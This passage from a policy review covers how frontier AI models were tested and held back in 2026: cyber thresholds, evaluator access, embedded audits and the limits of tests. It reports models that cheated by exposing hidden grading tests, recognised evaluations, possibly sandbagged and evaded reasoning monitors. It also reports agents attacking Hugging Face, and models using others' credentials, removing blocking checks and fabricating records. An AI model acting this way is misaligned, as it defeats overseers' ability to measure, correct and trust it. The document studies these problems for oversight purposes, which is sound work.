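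OpenAI's handling of Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, is the closest any developer has come to the sequence Karnofsky described. The company had published its threshold before it tested the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
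- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level. It paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, and Forlini understood the framework as a commitment to pause development at this threshold. In practice the pause was partial, as some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements while many other tasks waited.

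OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

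Experts then directed Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of the underlying computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. The testers saw the model do something very close to what the threshold describes, so they had less need to infer danger from a score. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described only a few, so calling the model Critical was fairly cautious.

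In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of simulations, and Astra never did.

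These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. Outsiders can compare Astra's abilities with a published threshold, but they have no such threshold for judging the decision to release it. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the result delayed the model.

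OpenAI could have decided otherwise, though at some legal risk under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. There is no public evidence that either law influenced the decision. OpenAI could also have interpreted its evidence less cautiously, as it did with its own ambiguous rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

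In Shevlane and colleagues' terms, this was a failed alignment evaluation. OpenAI had promised a "very high standard" of alignment for models with Astra's cyber abilities but had not published a failure rate that would block a release. The company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. This is still the clearest case in which a bad test result stopped a developer's planned public release. The cause is a little less certain because OpenAI had stopped much of its work with its most capable models only days earlier, after an incident, and may have judged the results more severely than it would have in the spring.

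### Restraint without a binding promise

There is a good case that the program works without binding promises. Developers responded to worrying results with extra safeguards in 2025, a restricted release in April 2026, and a partial halt and a shelved model later that year. Their responses became stricter as the models became more dangerous, which is what Karnofsky intended. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview only weeks after giving up its commitment to pause, so it must have had other reasons to restrict the model. Fear of lawsuits, attention from national security agencies and the need to keep large customers' trust may be enough to make developers act on worrying results.

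Outsiders mostly hear about restraint when a company announces it. If a developer gets a bad result, decides the test was flawed and carries on, it may never have to tell anyone, so the known cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are. In some of those cases, the developer also gave up fairly little by holding back. OpenAI needed to repair its security after the Hugging Face attack whatever its tests showed, and calling a model too powerful for general release can be good publicity. The program's founders worried most about a long delay while a less careful competitor caught up, and none of the completed delays lasted long enough to test that concern.

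The Fable 5 order supports the sceptics in another way. A finding did stop a model over its developer's objections, but officials and executives spent a day arguing about what the finding meant. They had no agreed measure of severity, and the argument took place during an unrelated feud. Thresholds set in advance were supposed to make that kind of improvisation unnecessary.

Test results therefore still have consequences. They clearly informed what developers did, and in 2026 they sometimes held models back. But they did much less to bind developers. Developers had published capability thresholds in only three of these cases, and Astra was the only one in which a company held back work because a model might have reached a threshold. Even then, OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

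| Case | Finding | Threshold stated in advance? | Who decided? | What did the decision hold back, and for how long? | Could the developer have gone ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons | Yes | Anthropic | Nothing known; it added safeguards | Yes, by breaking or changing its policy |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI could not rule out "High" biological capability | Yes | OpenAI | Nothing known; it added safeguards | Yes, by breaking or changing its framework |
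| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws | No | Anthropic | General release; a safeguarded model of the same class followed in about two months | Yes, freely |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon's narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 | No | Commerce Department | All public access to Fable 5, for 19 days; Mythos 5 partly returned sooner | Not lawfully, unless a court overturned the order |
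| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Mainly an incident, the Hugging Face attack | No | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | "Critical" cyber capability, first suspected and then confirmed | Yes | OpenAI | Some development, for several weeks; release, for an unknown time; full cyber access, beyond launch | Yes, at some legal risk in California and the EU |
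| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Only a general standard | OpenAI | The planned October release, with no end date reported at the time | Probably, at some legal risk |

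## Who gets access to models and who sees the results

Most outside testers in 2026 needed permission to examine models. UK AISI and CAISI could do so only if the developer agreed, and in September the White House showed that it could also interrupt such an arrangement. Access helps the program only if testers see enough of a model, early enough, to learn something that could change a decision. During the same months, federal officials published less about their own testing, while Anthropic and OpenAI began to show a few private evaluators more than almost any outsider had seen before.

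### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

Suppose a tester with access only to a new model's public interface gives it fifty hacking tasks, and it completes five. The tester may not be able to tell whether the model lacked the skill or its safeguards blocked it. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still relied on public products and public information. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

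Someone who tests a model before release might get the same low score as someone who tests it afterward, but the developer can still act on the early result. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities including hacking, laboratory planning and deception.

Evaluators can determine whether refusals caused a low score by testing a version of the model without safeguards. CAISI often receives such versions, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, have both tested versions of this kind.

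The model could still be failing on purpose, and testers who can read its raw chain of thought may find the point where it decided to fail. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR could therefore assess companies as well as models, but the participants approved which non-public information it could disclose.

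An evaluator can learn things from staff and records that a test score doesn't show. The evaluator might learn, for example, that the model did much better in the company's own trials, or that nobody read the alerts from its monitoring system. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe dangers arise while a developer is still using a model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an evaluator who received only the finished model would have come too late to prevent the attack.

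| Kind of access | Question it helps answer | Who had it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from the released model? | Any customer |
| Early version | Does the model have an ability that the developer should deal with before release? | UK AISI, with GPT-6 Astra |
| Version without safeguards | How much could the model help someone who defeated the safeguards or stole the weights? | CAISI, METR and SecureBio, among others |
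| Raw chain of thought | Did the model lack the ability, or did it hold back? | METR, for its Frontier Risk Report |
| Staff and records | Does the company monitor its own AI systems and follow its own rules? | METR, at Anthropic |

### The American request to test first

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it in early September 2026. It did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to the model (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold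 new AI models*).

On 24 September, Politico reported a broader policy. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that testing by the US first had been the policy for every new frontier model.

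The British test of Astra is consistent with that claim if American agencies had already examined the model, since the request was about who went first. OpenAI declined to comment. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give foreign partners access "as quickly as possible", which suggests that officials had some say in that access.

Testing at home first has a reasonable security rationale. A model that finds software flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, and every additional copy or account adds a risk of a leak. But UK AISI has more staff and money than CAISI, so the request delayed the better-equipped tester. If a developer releases a model while UK AISI is waiting, the institute's findings can no longer influence the release. Both companies launched new models on 22 September, so even a short wait could have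 used up the available time.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the policy. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure it. He was confident that the testing would continue, but said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

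Revocable access still counts as survival by the standard of 2023, since the first government testers also depended on developers' goodwill, and UK AISI regained its access after the dispute. It is much less satisfactory given what the founders wanted. They wanted outsiders to examine a model before release because it might be dangerous, and Mythos 5.1 belonged to a family whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. If testers lose access to the models that worry governments most, a long record of completed tests is weak evidence of their ability to catch a serious danger. Testers who can lose access may also become more tactful about their findings.

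The European Commission, by contrast, doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for access.

### A testing framework that only participants can read

Federal agencies finished the voluntary testing framework required by Executive Order 14409 on time, at the beginning of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials also kept the framework itself private, although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

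On 4 August, administration officials told a few technology companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry's objection that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there was no sign that it had been released by early December.

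Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the review covers the right dangers. In AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim says "we wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities that governments then use.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake in either step. The agency sets the standard with the Treasury and CISA, but the director alone makes the final decision.

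Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers have secure facilities, already work with the agencies involved, and don't depend on money from AI developers. They could catch technical errors without revealing classified tests. But the government funds them, so they would do less to reassure a company that suspected officials of favoring a competitor. The agencies would also still make the final decision, and Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and resources.

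CAISI's role is unclear. The June order gave it no part in the review, and the Commerce Department declined to tell Axios why (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). That month an aggregator page, NBot's *AI Policy and White House Tech Team Instability* (2026), claimed that CAISI had been ordered to stop "public model evaluations" and that oversight was moving to classified national security agencies.

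The first part of the claim fits Transformer's report on CAISI's unpublished assessments, but the center kept testing. It examined Fable 5's safeguards that month, and its October guidance on AI incidents drew on its experience with secure testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

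### What secrecy can justify

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of their testing secret. If they published a hacking benchmark, developers could train models to pass it, and attackers could learn which abilities the government feared or had failed to test. A published report that a model can break into a certain kind of system helps criminals until someone fixes the flaw. Companies may also share more information with officials they trust not to publish it.

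These reasons apply to test questions, unfixed flaws and perhaps exact thresholds. They are much weaker for the framework, which officials had not classified. A tester can also publish results while keeping the questions secret. Scale AI did this with DualChem, and in July NIST launched a program that tests models on data it keeps private.

The government could similarly report how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and whether any model met the threshold. An attacker would learn very little from this, but Congress and the public could see whether developers were taking part.

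### Proposals for evaluators inside the companies

Private auditors face the same conflict between confidentiality and disclosure. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's claims, and examines the company as a whole. They think leading developers should aim for this level soon.

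At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level, so even a very good audit today depends partly on trusting the company. Labeling each audit with its level would help because a company can accurately call either a brief check or a deep investigation "independent."

The group also worries about auditors who need repeat business from the companies they examine. It wants auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer. A nonprofit overseer could withdraw accreditation from auditors who fell short. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but such rules would also constrain both organizations.

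Charnock and colleagues focus on one method, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators usually work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Regulators already use on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The method had two trials in 2026:

- In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.
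- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The first trial suggests that even a small team can find problems that a company's own staff missed. The second shows how much an investigation can suffer when evaluators have to negotiate access after an incident. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies and evaluators to agree on access terms beforehand and run assessments continuously.

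### What Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

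Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. The six members have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the team separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

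Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August Risk Report. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier could publish without approval but would have to accept some redactions.

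On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge.

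| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's first agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | Whatever employees doing similar work can see, with reasons for any refusal | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Resources that OpenAI and the evaluator agree each assessment needs |
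| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Indefinitely, by Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports by Apollo; nothing by Transluce about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What can the company remove? | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable |

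Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within an assessment of misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI had yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what the employee had said.

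Zvi also objected that the evaluators had no access to the company's Slack and could talk only to certain staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought Altman was retreating from his pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had seen outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access that the pledge should already have given them. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, which had reportedly accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. But the published terms support their main point, since an evaluator with an employee's access wouldn't need a separate agreement for each set of records.

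OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, whose signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Reuters reported. That reading is plausible, since the accord doesn't promise employee-like access. OpenAI is doing well by the accord's terms, but it has only started a set of pilot projects toward meeting Altman's pledge.

METR's position at Anthropic is the best evidence that access has improved since 2025, because METR can examine the company's practices and publish its findings. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Illinois's compulsory audits are more than a year away.

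Even an evaluator who sees everything can't delay a model's release under either company's published terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in real decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody acts. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to share information on how its test results affect release decisions.

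## Whether the tests can still support a decision

Even an evaluator who works on site at the company and has access to its internal records depends on tests. A test can support a decision only if a dangerous model gets a different result from a safe one. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three results so far apart that the model could have looked fairly ordinary or far ahead of its competitors.

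### When a model outgrows the test

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how often the model finishes each task and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

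GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its interim submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

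The lowest and highest figures are best read as limits. METR's usual rule in effect assumes that, without cheating, the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the opposite rule assumes that it would have succeeded on all of them. The true figure is presumably between the two, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

Suppose a developer had promised to withhold any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week, until it had stronger safeguards. This threshold is invented.

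| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Decision based on the estimate | Decision based on the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release | Withhold, just |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Withhold | Withhold |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Withhold | Withhold |

The model behaved the same way in every row, so the choice of scoring rule alone reverses the decision based on the estimate. METR's usual rule is the least cautious of the three for this purpose, although it is a sensible way to measure honest work.

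A cautious developer could use the top of the interval instead and withhold the model under every scoring rule. But 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and the top of an interval that wide would exceed almost any threshold. The promise would then mean withholding any model that METR can't measure. That might be a good policy, and it resembles Anthropic's old rule for models it couldn't clear, but it is much stricter than a 40-hour limit appears to be.

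METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgment based partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI could also have blocked METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

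The method works much better on models within its range. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to just under 6 hours. That whole interval is far below the invented threshold, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

Other tests are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of new models. Once a model has completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, the test can show whether later models succeed more often, but not whether they could complete a harder attack. Testers can write harder tasks, but METR's method also requires knowing how long each task takes a person. Timing people on month-long tasks would take months, and developers now release new models faster than that.

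### When a model recognizes the test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model mentioned testing much more often in its reasoning as an experimental training run went on. Shevlane and colleagues had feared this kind of evaluation awareness. OpenAI has since said that each generation of its models recognizes tests more easily, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models are better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent responses from the tools they use, and obstacles that look planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next.

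Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a task. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

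The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. A model respected the warning 61 percent of the time when it guessed correctly, but only 23 percent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. In those cases it presumably took the warning for one of the malicious instructions.

Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation with an experiment. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their scores. Telling them the right purpose of the evaluation raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered their scores. The experiment is good evidence that a safety score can partly measure how well a model guesses what its examiners want, although the test cases matched real ones only approximately and all six models came from one company.

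A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar danger, a model that behaves better when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to offer the model an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

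peralice did this work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. It fits the OpenAI experiment fairly well, though, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Its excellent record on honeypots may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognize honeypots.

Evaluation awareness can also make a disappointing capability score hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Its scores on OpenAI's broader biology tests fell slightly. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Zvi suspects the model was sandbagging, or deliberately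 underperforming. The testers may instead have measured different skills, and their scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

A partial remedy is to build tests from real use. *Deployment simulation* takes the opening parts of anonymized conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* presents this as a way to reduce evaluation awareness and find unusual failures before customers do. But the model may still notice that it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations the method needs, which makes the most realistic tests the hardest for them to repeat.

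METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected the misbehavior and shared incidents with its evaluators. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehavior. That view is reasonable, but it makes a release rule hard to write, because both a bad record and a clean one may be cause for concern.

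### From a high score to actual harm

Even an accurate test of a model's knowledge may not show how much the model would help someone do harm. Frontier models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but a novice in a laboratory also has to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of laboratory comparison that Karnofsky had described in 2024. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged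 the results did not know who was in which group.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to about a 2.6-fold increase.

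There were also signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In an analysis designed after they saw the low success rates, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

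Participants often struggled to get useful help from the models, which frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Written tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice. But a trial with inexperienced users may understate how much it would help someone with practice, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

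The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about models on sale in late 2026. They included Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. Participants used versions without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the null result. But the trial had too little statistical power for that result to show that Anthropic was too cautious.

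Such trials are slow, which limits their use in release decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the paper appeared about six months after the last session. A developer that waited for this kind of evidence before every release would fall several models behind. If it doesn't wait, it must rely on quicker tests whose connection to real harm is much less certain.

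### What a clean result can't establish

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu made the more general argument that it is much harder to show that a model lacks a hidden property, such as a concealed objective, than to show that it has a capability. Testers can show that a model has a capability by watching it succeed. But a model that hides an objective during testing can leave exactly the same record as a model without one.

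Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. The odds that a model has a hidden objective, after it passes a test, are:

odds before the test × (chance of passing with the objective ÷ chance of passing without it)

Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and models without one always pass the test. If a model with the objective would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If it would recognize the test and always pass, the chance stays at 10 percent, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test.

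Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when independent testers can't reproduce the check, or when the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They reviewed 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks and argued that many of them rely on knowledge that outside testers can't currently obtain. In their view, commercial pressure, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests encourage governments to accept weak evidence.

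Seth and Sankarapu somewhat overstate their claim about the law. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law even when nobody can verify the underlying safety claim. They also checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. Their objection is stronger against the EU's code of practice, which requires a developer to justify its conclusion that the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable.

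They want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well as their answers. A *linear probe*, for instance, is a simple classifier used to detect a pattern in that activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In routine use, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 percent of them would still produce about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

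Probes also require access to a model's internals, and developers might train models to satisfy them. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary pilot that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. Their case against relying on behavior alone is stronger than their case that these methods are ready to replace it.

### What tests still do well

Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioral tests are enough to show that a capability exists. A model can pretend to be weak, but it can't easily fake breaking into a well-protected browser. Cheating or leaked answers can produce a false success, so testers need to inspect the work. If they rule those out, the success is strong evidence of the capability.

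Tests can also catch misbehavior that a model doesn't hide. The internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also showed that it was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has given automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their work and fabricated records.

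Tests based on past failures can also help developers improve a model. OpenAI built some from incidents involving an internal model that worked on long tasks, and said that better results on them led to safer behavior in actual use. The claim is the company's own, but it concerns the most important connection, between test scores and what happens after deployment.

Tests can also be used to rank the models that take them. The testing company Gray Swan compared how often models exploited flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the assigned task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, even if neither number predicts behavior in ordinary use.

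Small differences in such a ranking are less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but it also showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Gray Swan reported the same 4.1 percent rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while in peralice's benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. A developer also can't tell from a ranking whether even the best model is safe enough to release.

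These strengths suit one half of an if-then commitment. A positive result can justify stopping because it shows the danger exists. The original program also let developers continue when tests found nothing, and a clean result is much weaker support for that decision when the model may have recognized the test.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case reverses the default by requiring the developer to give reasons for developing or deploying a system, so a test that finds nothing, or can't measure the model, isn't enough by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them as a way for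 AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

On 28 September 2026, the day news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

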